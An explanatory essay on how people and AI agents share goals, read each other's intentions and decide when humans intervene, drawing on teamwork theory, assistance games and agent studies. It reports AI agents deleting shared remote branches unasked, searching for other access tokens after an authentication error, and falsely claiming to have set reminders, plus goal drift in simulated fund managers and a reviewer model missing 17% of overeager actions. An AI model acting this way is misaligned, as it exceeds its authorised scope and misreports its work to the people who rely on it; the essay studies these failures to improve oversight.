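# Working with AI agents: shared goals, readable intentions and when people should step in

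## What changes when the AI partner is an agent that keeps pursuing a goal?

In human–agent collaboration, a person sets a goal and an AI agent chooses and carries out many of the steps towards it. Most of today's agents run on large language models and act through tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. People use them to write software, book travel, buy supplies and search the scientific literature. Research on this collaboration borrows heavily from older studies of human teams, cockpit automation and robots. Most of it deals with one of three problems: how to get the agent's goal to match what people want, how people can tell what the agent is about to do, and which decisions the agent should leave to a person.

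One small accident involved all three. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of cases in which the company's agents took initiative the user had not intended. In one, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Local branches are on the developer's machine, and remote branches are on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete them.

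The trouble started with the user's four-word request, which was ambiguous. "Old" could mean finished, untouched for months, or just older than this week's work, and the user may have meant only local branches. The agent chose an interpretation on its own.

The user could have learned more about the agent's plan from some steps than from others. Listing branches is harmless and fits several plans, including printing the list and asking the user what to do. The pattern revealed more, since anyone who saw what it matched could have told which branches were about to be deleted. Anthropic's account includes no message to the user between the pattern and the deletion, though it is a short summary and may leave one out.

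In hindsight, it seems clear that the agent should have checked with the user between the match and the delete. Listing and matching change nothing, but Anthropic classes the delete as irreversible and destructive. Answering a question at that point would have taken the user a few seconds.

Any one of these repairs would probably have saved the branches, but it is less clear which fault caused the incident. Anthropic attributes it to a "misinterpreted instruction" and, in the next sentence, to an overeager model. By the company's own definitions these are different faults, although the user sees the same result from both. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve of, whereas an agent that misreads the instruction has the wrong goal.

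### Agents, principals and scope

An agent, as the term is used here, is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools in pursuit of a goal. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and it often has more than one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for how its models should behave, notes that instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build on the model and from users, and that these can conflict. An agent's actions can also affect people who are not its principals, like the colleagues whose work was on the shared server.

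A persistent objective is a goal the agent keeps pursuing across many steps or sessions without anyone asking again. Persistence is most of what makes an agent useful, but it also means the agent doesn't stop when it meets an obstacle. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. A simple program would have printed the error and stopped, but the agent began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking.

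An agent's scope is the set of actions that its principal has authorised, which is smaller than the set of actions that would serve the goal. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that has to plan a holiday within a budget. Because more money would make for a better trip, the agent emails the user's boss to ask for a raise, which nobody authorised it to do.

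Anthropic offers an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks some of an agent's actions before they run. It treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Applied to every action, this rule would defeat the purpose of delegation, since people hand over a goal so that they don't have to spell out the steps. But Anthropic lets file reads and edits inside the project skip the reviewer, so the rule applies to actions that can do real damage. OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while controlling its side effects in the world. OpenAI (2025) also lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the impact of a model's errors. Both companies therefore give an agent wide scope for actions that are easy to undo and narrow scope for the rest. These limits are hard to enforce, and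 the reviewer missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's test set.

### Why a tool or an adviser is easier to supervise

If the developer had given the same four words to a tool that answers once, it would have listed the branches that nobody had touched for ninety days and stopped. An adviser, such as a chatbot with no access to the machine, would have suggested a delete command for the developer to copy and run, ideally after reading it, whereas an agent runs the command itself.

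An adviser and an agent could use the same language model, but they differ in who acts last before the branches go. An adviser's mistake can do harm only if a person acts on it, so there is a check that nobody has to design. That check is imperfect. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that early advice from an algorithm anchors people's reasoning and makes them search less for errors. With an agent, there is no such check unless somebody builds it in.

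Older digital assistants acted on their own only within narrow limits. As Bansal and colleagues describe them, a request such as setting an alarm went to a component that matched it to one stored skill, and the assistant didn't adapt to the result. An agent may take hundreds of actions to carry out one request, some in fractions of a second or in parallel, and choose each based on the last result.

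Lou and colleagues describe three sources of uncertainty with such an agent. The agent revises its steps as it goes, so nobody can know its whole course of action at the start. Its output is fluent whether or not good evidence supports it. The agent itself may also change between sessions, when its developer updates the model or gives it access to more tools, which is one reason an agreement about goals may not last. Lou and colleagues were writing a commentary and report no experiment, so they argue where trouble should come from but do not measure how much comes from each source. Still, it is hard to dispute that the agent's full course cannot be known in advance. They add that early steps can commit the agent to later ones. A person who waits for the finished result, as one would with an adviser, may therefore find that the agent made the important choices much earlier.

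### What joint work requires

Researchers who study human teams use the term "situation awareness" for what such a person would need. In the scheme that Lou and colleagues take from Endsley (1995), it has three levels: perceiving the relevant cues, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A developer watching the branch agent would have to notice the command that lists remote branches, understand that the pattern stands for "old", and foresee that the agent would delete branches on the shared server. Someone who did the first two but didn't foresee the deletion would still have lost the branches, despite following the work quite well.

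Lou and colleagues argue that each level gets harder with an agent. Perceiving now means spotting when the agent changes course, rather than noticing a recommendation, and the shift may show up only as a small change on the screen. Understanding means judging how the agent has divided up the task, and a misjudgment may not cause a visible error for some time. Projecting includes predicting how the agent will trade one objective against another. A person and an agent can agree on every fact about the branches and still disagree about how much risk of losing work to accept for a tidy server. Lou and colleagues coin the term "projection congruence" for the degree to which a person and an agent expect the same futures and weigh objectives alike. How to measure it is still an open question.

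People in a team keep their awareness aligned through shared mental models, meaning compatible pictures of the work and of each other. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) separates taskwork models (goals, procedures, equipment, constraints) from teamwork models (roles, norms, who is good at what). In the branch case, the taskwork model would include what counts as old, and the teamwork model would include who may delete other people's work. Teammates whose models are well aligned can anticipate each other with little talk. The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reports that Mathieu and colleagues found that teams in a flight-combat simulation interacted better and had better outcomes when members shared models of both task and team. The evidence is thinner for teams that include software agents. The same review describes simulations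 with mixed teams of people and agents in which the researchers could not evaluate the agents' mental models, and so could say less about how the team as a whole was thinking.

Lindley and colleagues stress that "shared" doesn't require team members to know the same things, only to know enough about their differences to coordinate. When they write that an agent "understands" something, they mean only the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. The people on a team may also disagree among themselves. In a small scientific team they followed, an agent put structured questions to the group one at a time, and a single question drew three different answers from three members. This is an anecdote from a study of four participants, but it is a reason not to treat "what the user wants" as a fact the agent can simply look up.

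The parties must also be willing to maintain their shared models. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) calls this willingness the basic compact, an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. The parties usually have to relax some of their own short-term goals. Drivers on a motorway, for example, have different destinations, but each gives up a little freedom so that everyone arrives safely. The parties must also constantly renew the compact, repair mistaken assumptions when they find them, and signal before they drop out of the joint work.

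Several of the ten challenges follow from this. An agent has to model what the other participants intend and be reasonably predictable to them. It has to make its status, intentions and upcoming actions obvious. People must be able to direct it as conditions and priorities change, and it must be able to negotiate goals. Klein and colleagues contrast this negotiation with planning software that takes in a set of goals and returns a complete plan. As an example of failure, they cite highly automated flight systems in airliners, which have left pilots wondering what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

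In 2004, Klein and colleagues saw no automation, existing or on the horizon, that could enter fully into such a compact. Language models have partly changed this, since an agent can now take a goal in ordinary words, state a plan and discuss a change to it. But its actions may not match what it says. Klein and colleagues also noted that the more an agent adapts, the less predictable it may become, a tension that has probably grown since.

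For people who build such systems, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, reduce the requirements to three conditions for joint work between people and robots:

- Observability: each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the team, task and environment, visible to the others, who can interpret what they see.
- Predictability: each party's actions are predictable enough for others to rely on when they plan their own.
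- Directability: each party can direct the others and take direction from them, through commands or through something as light as a warning.

Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" for two things worth distinguishing. One is whether behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The other, legibility, is whether an observer can infer the goal from the behaviour so far. The branch agent was perfectly predictable to someone who knew it aimed to purge the server. The user had difficulty because listing branches revealed so little about that aim.

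More of each condition isn't always better, and Johnson and colleagues ask designers to provide enough of each, not as much as possible. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a user's social media accounts and reports every draft and schedule change. The user gets so many reports that they miss the one saying the agent has moved a post to coincide with a sensitive industry event.

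### How the three problems depend on each other

Delegation creates new needs. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a guide dog. A blind person uses the dog because they cannot see the way, but once the dog leads, the person needs some way to control where it goes. Similarly, a developer who hands the branches to an agent no longer has to delete them, but needs to see the agent's plan and be able to stop it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) write in *How to make automated systems team players* that users have to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and be able to redirect it when they recognise a need to intervene. Intervening here means stopping, correcting or taking over the agent's work, and users who cannot see that work have nothing to prompt them to intervene.

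Klein and colleagues describe a flight crew that cannot see what the automation is doing. Ice builds up on one wing, and the automation compensates for the uneven lift without showing it. The pilots could take over at any time, but they don't notice the problem until the system nears the limit of what it can correct, and then they take over too late or unprepared.

A little arithmetic shows how the problems multiply. Let *p* be the share of an agent's consequential actions that go against what its principal wants. Let *a* be the share of those bad actions that the agent puts before a person, and *r* the share of what the person sees that he or she recognises as wrong and stops. The share of consequential actions that do harm is then

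*p* × (1 − *a* × *r*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4% of the agent's proposed actions are bad (*p*). If the agent refers every bad action to a person who recognises half of them (*r* = 50%), harm falls to 2%. If the person can't read the agent's intentions, *r* is zero and harm stays at 4% however often the agent asks. If the goal is poorly shared and *p* doubles to 8%, referring every bad action to the first person only brings harm down to 4%, the same as the original rate without human review.

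The formula overstates the benefit of human review because it treats *a* and *r* as independent. An agent doesn't know which of its actions are bad, so raising *a* means asking about more harmless ones too. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic reports that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Asking about everything therefore lowers *r*. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an agent should give advance notice of steps its user would find surprising and say little about those the user already expects. To do that, it needs a fair idea of what the user expects, so the quality of its questions depends on how well the two share a goal.

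## How can people and an agent come to share a goal?

Two parties can want the same outcome without sharing a goal. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of a driver who leads another towards home until the follower knows the way. Each intends to do his part for as long as the other does, and each knows this about the other. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he can no longer intend to lead him there, so he drops the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from driving off. This possibility causes problems even between considerate drivers. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and carry on without him.

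To repair this, Levesque and colleagues define a joint persistent goal. They start with a single party. A party has a persistent goal *p* for a reason *q* if it believes *p* is not yet the case, wants *p* to come about, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* has come about, that *p* never will, or that *q* no longer holds.

The obvious way to extend this to two parties is to put a mutual belief wherever the definition has a belief. A belief is mutual if both parties hold it, each believes that the other holds it, and so on. This version breaks down when one party privately discovers that *p* is impossible. That party has to give up the goal, but the other knows nothing about it, so the mutual belief that should have ended the commitment is missing. The final definition therefore asks for less. The parties begin by mutually believing that *p* is not yet the case and that both want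 it. From then on, until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or without a reason, each can count on the other to be in one of three states:

- still wanting *p*;
- believing that *p* is achieved, and wanting both of them to know it;
- believing that *p* is impossible, and wanting both of them to know it.

Levesque and colleagues prove that a party who privately learns that the goal is achieved or out of reach acquires a new persistent goal of making that known to the other. The duty to report therefore follows from the commitment and needs no separate promise. They think this is why contracts normally have concrete deliverables, since a contractor has to be able to show that the work is done. If the reason for the goal lapses, the parties are released only when both believe that it has lapsed. If a traveller's meeting is cancelled, the agent booking her flight stays committed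 until it learns of the cancellation. Cohen and Levesque (1991) return to the same convoy in *Teamwork*.

Mutual belief is a demanding requirement when the user may be asleep while the agent works. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) show by example that joint behaviour can occur without it. They argue that joint behaviour does, in a sense, require a variant called action-stamped common belief.

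The philosopher Michael Bratman starts from the way individuals plan. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists the three features of Bratman's 1992 account of "shared cooperative activity": mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, illustrates the intentions behind such activity with two people travelling to Boston. Each intends that they travel together, and that this happen partly through the other's intention, so locking the other person in the boot of the car would not count. Each also intends that their sub-plans fit together and that they respond to one another on the way. Other things equal, each keeps the intention only as long as the other does. All of this is largely open to both of them.

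The two accounts differ on what the parties owe each other. Bratman doesn't think shared intention always brings obligations. If I intend that we travel together and know that you can't manage your luggage, consistency gives me a reason to help, whether or not I owe it to you. He also lets the travellers have different reasons for the trip, which makes his account easier to apply to a machine. So does his claim that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, but that other mechanisms might also make joint action possible. A user may want a tidy server because of Friday's release, while the agent tidies it because of how its developer trained it. They can still coordinate if their plans mesh.

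### Which conditions present agents meet

If an agent's "beliefs" and "wants" are just its records and actions, current agents can do well at meshing their plans with the user's, because they can change a plan when the user objects. They can also support the user's part of the work. But an agent committed to a goal is dangerous if it doesn't stay within its scope, as with the agent in the previous section that went looking for other access tokens.

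Agents have more trouble matching how long the user stays committed to a goal. An agent may carry on after the user has lost interest, or lose the goal gradually over a long run, which researchers call goal drift. It may also stop running while the user still relies on it, and then it cannot report anything. Levesque and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the parties can always reach mutual belief about the goal, which isn't true of many deployed agents.

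In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents promise to follow up when they can't. They gave language models 293 requests such as "Tell me when the CI run on my PR finishes" (a CI run is a set of automatic tests on a code change). In the barest setup, the model had no tools and no information about whether it would ever run again without a new message. Four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of their responses. In 37.2% they promised something they had no way to do, and in 8.7% they falsely claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. Its rate was lower mostly because it told users that it couldn't follow up.

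These rates call for some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol also graded the responses, including its own, and the grading flagged some honest replies as failures. The problem is still common in small models, as Tang and colleagues calculate that at least 31.5% of their responses would count as failures after correcting for these errors. The researchers also wrote just over half of the requests themselves, and these drew more failures than requests from real voice-assistant commands, on which about one response in four failed.

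The small models failed partly because they didn't know what they could not do between messages, and partly because they promised things without doing them. Telling them these limits in plain sentences cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0%. When the models had a scheduler, the same kind of information made no difference to the failure rate, because some of them still said "I'll remind you at 9 am" without setting the reminder. Stricter instructions to use the scheduler or say no removed some of these failures, but made the models refuse more requests that they could have served. Having a checker flag bad replies for the model to rewrite worked better and caused few extra refusals, but rewriting only removes the promise of a reminder, and the user still doesn't get one.

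### Assistance games

A joint persistent goal assumes that both parties know what *p* is. In the branch case, the agent didn't know *p* because it never learned what the user meant by "old". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now often call such models assistance games.

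The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions. Its reward function depends on a parameter, θ, which stands for what the human cares about. Both players know how likely each starting state and each value of θ is, but only the human sees the actual θ. At every step, both see the state, choose an action, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. They try to maximise the sum of these rewards, giving later rewards less weight.

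The game improves on an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches someone act and works out what reward would make that behaviour optimal. A robot that learned this way from someone's morning routine might come to want coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person performs the task as efficiently as possible, which is often a poor way to teach it. In the game, the robot's reward is the human's reward, so the robot has a reason to learn θ. The human's reward depends on what the robot does later, so the human has a reason to teach. Neither player gets a separate bonus for teaching or learning.

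Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches: two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At first every value of θ is equally likely, so its mean is 1/2. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 of one kind is worth 45 on average. With no other information, the robot should therefore make 50 of each.

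Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise, and the robot knows this. When the robot sees two staples, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the initial probability of each θ by the probability that a human with that θ would make two staples. That second probability is one if θ is below 1/3 and zero if it is above. The robot's new belief is spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot acting alone from then on should behave as if θ were equal to that mean. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for the mixture and 15 for 90 paperclips.

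The same example shows why the human does best when her actions teach the robot about θ. If she cared only about her own turn, she would make two staples whenever θ was below 1/2. A robot expecting this would see two staples, infer a mean of 1/4 for θ and make 90 more. If θ is really 0.49, her two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The two choices break even when 92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

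Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert demonstrations with demonstrations designed to teach, using a simulated grid where some squares carried more reward than others. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot estimated the rewards more accurately and performed better after the teaching demonstrations. In one run, the expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas. A program played the human, so the result shows how people should teach this kind of learner but not whether they actually teach that way.

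The office-supply robot acts only once, so it cannot ask anything. A robot with more turns can have a reason to give up some reward now to learn about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot learning to make coffee. It asks what the button with the steam symbol does, or tries making a cup under guidance, even if the first results are undrinkable.

### What if the robot has the wrong model of the person?

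All of this depends on the robot's assumptions about how people choose. Suppose the human much prefers paperclips, with θ = 0.9, but makes two staples because the wire for paperclips is in another room. The robot then makes 90 more staples, worth 9 to her, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. It can't recover from the mistake, however many paperclips she makes later, because its belief gives zero probability to any θ above 1/3 and Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

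A simple remedy is to have the robot allow for mistakes. If it assumes that she picks at random three times in ten, seeing her make two staples moves its mean estimate of θ to 0.27 rather than 0.17. It still makes 90 staples, but θ = 0.9 remains possible and later evidence can correct the estimate. If the robot allows for too many mistakes, assuming that nine choices in ten are random, its estimate barely moves and it makes 50 of each, as if it had seen nothing. Similarly, when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be in the grid task, the robot lost the least reward at an intermediate setting.

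Random mistakes are easier to handle than behavior with a systematic cause, such as wire in another room or an effort to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, so a robot that assumes these users are simply doing the task as well as they can will misread them. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to compute solutions with much less computation, which also lets designers drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In their solutions, the human teaches and the robot interprets the actions as teaching, which gets the human more reward. But designers still have to supply a description of how people choose, and that description can still be wrong.

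*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a design for agents built on language models. The language model would suggest what a particular person wants, and a separate record would hold the evidence, uncertainty and history behind each suggestion. People could inspect and revise the record. In the staples case, someone could delete the false inference instead of trying to outweigh it with better demonstrations. This seems the most practical of the replies, provided people look at the record.

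None of the replies addresses the assumption that the human knows θ and that θ stays fixed. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bond and colleagues (2008) in which people asked to list their objectives left out ones they later recognised as important. People can't teach an agent a preference they haven't yet noticed. The optimal solutions also assume that someone can program both players to follow a coordinated strategy, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". I would therefore take the game as an explanation of why an agent should be uncertain about its goal, rather than as a design for an agent.

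### What an answer is worth

An agent can avoid some of the difficulty of reading behaviour by asking questions. In the office-supply game, a robot that learns nothing earns 50 on average. If it can ask whether θ is in the lowest, middle or highest third, its average rises to 66.7, compared with 67.8 for a robot that knows θ exactly. One question therefore recovers about 94% of what the robot loses by not knowing θ, though this doesn't account for the burden of interrupting someone. The game also overstates the benefit of asking, because the human always knows the answer and has no reason to lie. An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. Asking the developer whether to sort the branches by date, for example, would not have saved any of them.

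There is some evidence that language models also benefit from asking questions. Molinaro and colleagues describe CollabLLM, a training method by Wu and colleagues (2025) that scores a model's reply by how well a simulated conversation goes afterwards. Models trained this way asked users to clarify vague requests instead of answering at once, and did better on their tasks. But simulated users may know what they want better than real users do.

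In Tang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol asked questions often without becoming unhelpful. When it had a scheduler, it used the tool in 34.8% of responses. In most of another 36.5%, it first asked for something, such as the time of the reminder, and it never refused a request it could have fulfilled. The tests ended after one turn, so they don't show whether answers to its questions would have led to the right reminders.

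### Plans that users and agents edit together

An agent can ask several questions at once by showing the user a plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft that does this. A lead agent first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then lists the steps in ordinary language, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes or request a new plan, and work starts only when the user accepts. If the lead agent later finds the plan needs changing, it has to get the user's approval again.

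Mozannar and colleagues expect this to expose misunderstandings before the agent spends minutes or hours acting on them. It also lets users add what they know, which can correct the agent's method even when the request was clear. If someone asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, for example, the agent may plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. Some users will also be better planners than the agent, and a user who has approved a plan may not need to watch its execution so closely.

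These are hypotheses behind the design, and the last one also carries a risk, because a user who stops watching after approving a plan will be slower to notice when the agent departs from it. Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language over a program because users can read and edit it easily, although it is less flexible. But a step that reads "delete old branches" is as ambiguous as the original request, and the user could accept it while meaning something else. The details need to include the list of branches, or at least the rule for choosing them.

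Cocoa, a system for scientific research tasks, has a similar plan editor. According to Mozannar and colleagues, its users can assign each step to themselves or to the agent. Unlike Magentic-UI, it doesn't let the agent hand work to the user partway through, or revise the plan outside the planning phase. These limits matter if users discover what they want only after seeing some results.

Magentic-UI can save a successful plan and reuse it for similar tasks. This is convenient for booking the same shuttle every day, but a saved plan mostly records how to do a task rather than why the user wants it done. If the user's reasons change, the agent may repeat a routine that is no longer useful.

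### A lasting record of goals

Molinaro and colleagues want to store the reasons as well. They propose a goal layer, a lasting record that people and their AI systems can consult and update. Each entry records up to seven details: the desired outcome, who is responsible, who else has a stake, when it should happen, where the work takes place, why it matters and how to achieve it. The "why" links a goal to broader ones and the "how" links it to smaller ones. One task can serve several goals, and the record can also show that progress on one goal hinders another.

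For the branch request, such an entry might record that the developer wants a shorter list before Friday's release, that colleagues share the server, and that the work is limited to branches on the developer's own machine. An agent reading it would have had little reason to touch the remote branches. The entry would also outlast the session, so the developer wouldn't have to explain this again next week. People seem to do a lot of this explaining. Molinaro and colleagues cite Petridis and colleagues (2026), who found that people give AI systems more detailed and prescriptive instructions than they give human collaborators.

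Asking people to fill in every field would be tedious, so the system would infer some goals from documents, messages and actions. The record would mark which goals a person had stated or endorsed and which the system had only guessed. Molinaro and colleagues want people to review the guesses, partly because past behaviour is weak evidence of what someone wants to do next. Review may also affect motivation. In an experiment they cite by Chi and colleagues (2026), people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals an AI had written, even though the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated.

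Molinaro and colleagues propose the goal layer but report no test of it. The hardest part is probably keeping it up to date. Old entries could mislead an agent more than no entries, but frequent requests to confirm changes would burden users. Managers could also monitor workers through a detailed record of why they do their work. An agent can still act against a goal that is recorded accurately, which is why Molinaro and colleagues call the layer "infrastructure for alignment rather than a solution to alignment itself".

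### When principals disagree

So far we have assumed that there is one set of priorities to find. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention several people with competing objectives only as a possible extension, but their office-supply game can easily include them. Suppose the robot works for a manager with θ = 0.9, who wants paperclips, and an archivist with θ = 0.2, who wants staples. These numbers are invented, and the rewards follow from the same formula as before.

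| The robot makes | Manager's reward | Archivist's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 81 | 18 | 99 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 staples | 9 | 72 | 81 |

The robot could add up both people's rewards and pick the option with the highest total, an approach called aggregation. Here, making 50 of each wins by one point. This assumes that a point means the same for both people. If the manager's points counted double, making 90 paperclips would win by 180 to 150, and nothing in either person's behaviour shows which scale is right.

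Aggregation also assumes that people report their preferences honestly, but they now have a reason not to. A single human never gains by misleading the robot, because both want the same thing. With two people, the manager can gain by acting as if θ were 1. This raises the apparent total for 90 paperclips to 108, so the robot makes them, and her true reward rises from 50 to 81. If the archivist responds by pretending that paperclips are worthless to him, the robot goes back to making 50 of each, but now based on two false reports. Economists study rules that reward honest reporting in a field called mechanism design, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that an extension to groups would resemble it.

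Ranking the principals by priority avoids having to compare their rewards. If the manager ranks first, the robot makes 90 paperclips. OpenAI's rules for its models work roughly this way, with the company's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. A ranking assumes that someone has the authority to set it and that the agent can tell who gave each instruction. It suits questions of permission, such as whether a user may override a developer's safety limit. It helps less when the principals are colleagues of equal rank, and it does not account for how much the lower-ranked person loses. In this example, the manager gains 31 points over the even split and the archivist loses 32.

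In a negotiation, the agent leaves the choice to the people. This assumes that they are available and have time to talk before the agent must act, and that there is an outcome they both prefer to no agreement. If the robot makes nothing until they agree, both have a reason to accept 50 of each. If the manager can use the robot alone in the meantime, she already has 81 and will want something in return for sharing. On Bratman's account, shared intention gives people a framework for bargaining without requiring them to agree on their reasons, so the manager and the archivist only need to agree on what the robot will make.

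Once people and an agent have agreed on a goal, there is still the question of who can undo the agreement. In Tang and colleagues' scheme, a commitment specifies who owes an action, whom they owe it to, and what condition releases them. Release is simple when there is only one user. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) covers chats with several people. If the agent has promised the whole team a summary on Friday and one member tells it not to bother, the others may still be waiting for the summary. On Levesque and colleagues' account, a joint goal stands until everyone who shares it knows it is over, so the agent should at least tell the rest of the team before it stops.

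## Do the goals stay in step as the work goes on?

People and an agent agree on a goal at one moment, but the work may go on for weeks. Lou and colleagues argue that the agreement often won't last, because the agent's course of action, outputs and configuration can all change afterwards. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to spend two weeks reviewing the literature on a drug, and they agree on the question, length and deadline.

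On the first morning, the agent gets too many search results and decides to keep only papers published since 2020. The decision is small and sensible, but the agent then groups those papers by theme and builds an outline around the themes. By the time the researcher sees a draft, adding the older papers would mean starting again. Lou and colleagues call this trajectory uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about how far to believe any single output. If the agent writes in the draft that nobody has tested the drug in children, the researcher can't tell from the sentence whether the agent searched thoroughly or one database returned an error. The researcher can check that claim, but it's harder to check whether the review is balanced, since two competent readers may disagree.

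Regime uncertainty means that the "same" agent may behave differently next week. Its developer may have changed the model or its tools, but the collaboration itself can also change the agent's behavior. For example, the agent may record in its memory that the researcher liked a short summary and leave out details of method from then on, perhaps without her knowing.

### Can regular feedback widen the gap?

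Lou and colleagues think that checking in often, the obvious remedy, can backfire with an agent. Theories of teamwork generally assume that it helps, because each exchange brings out some discrepancy and both sides adjust. But an agent may revise its plan faster than a person can follow, so she corrects a version it has already abandoned. Each intermediate result may look reasonable by itself, so small departures can add up without her objecting. Her feedback also depends on what the agent chose to show her. If she praises the summary of recent papers, the agent looks for more like them, and she has even less reason to notice that the older ones are missing.

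Lou and colleagues wrote a commentary, not an experiment, but a simple model helps to see what their claim requires. Let *d* be the gap between what the agent is working towards and what the researcher wants. In each round, the agent builds on its earlier choices, which widens the gap by a share *g*. Her feedback then removes a share *c* of it. The new gap is

*d* × (1 + *g*) × (1 − *c*).

The gap shrinks only if *c* is larger than *g*/(1 + *g*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 20%. She must then remove more than a sixth of the gap each round to shrink it. If she removes 30%, about 17% of the original gap is left after ten rounds. If she removes only 10%, because most of the problem lies in papers she never sees, the gap more than doubles over the same ten rounds.

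Even in that case her feedback helped, since without it the gap would have grown sixfold. The updating itself does harm only if *c* is negative, meaning that her comments push the agent further in the wrong direction. Praise for a one-sided summary could do that. So the weak form of Lou and colleagues' claim, that feedback fails to keep up, is plausible. The strong form requires feedback that reinforces the error, which is probably less common.

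### Experiments on goal drift

Experiments on goal drift measure something like *g*, because nobody corrects the agent during the run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The stocks fell into two groups, and no purchase could serve both goals. At each step, representing one quarter, the agent received new prices and could trade.

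The competing pressure came from emails from unhappy investors and employees, news of rivals' success and distracting technical questions. None of these messages told the agent to change its goal. If it strayed anyway, it received news articles praising the new strategy. The researchers measured drift as the share of available money an agent put into the right stocks when left alone, minus the share it put there under pressure. An agent that goes from 90% to 40% has a drift score of 0.5.

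The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per setting. When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Surprisingly, the two more capable models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most on the profit goal, scoring above 0.9. They may have been better at noticing that the emails raised a real concern. Most of the drift disappeared with a more forceful prompt, which described profit as the "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore emissions.

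It removed less in a harder version, where the prompt told the agent to earn profits until the fund reached a certain size and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64. In 240 runs, it never put less of its new money into the right stocks than it did when left alone. Across the models, the larger failure was keeping the old stocks.

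To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly stayed low, so distance from the original instruction doesn't explain much. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant.

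All four models are now outdated. Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare later models, because it was already too easy for Sonnet.

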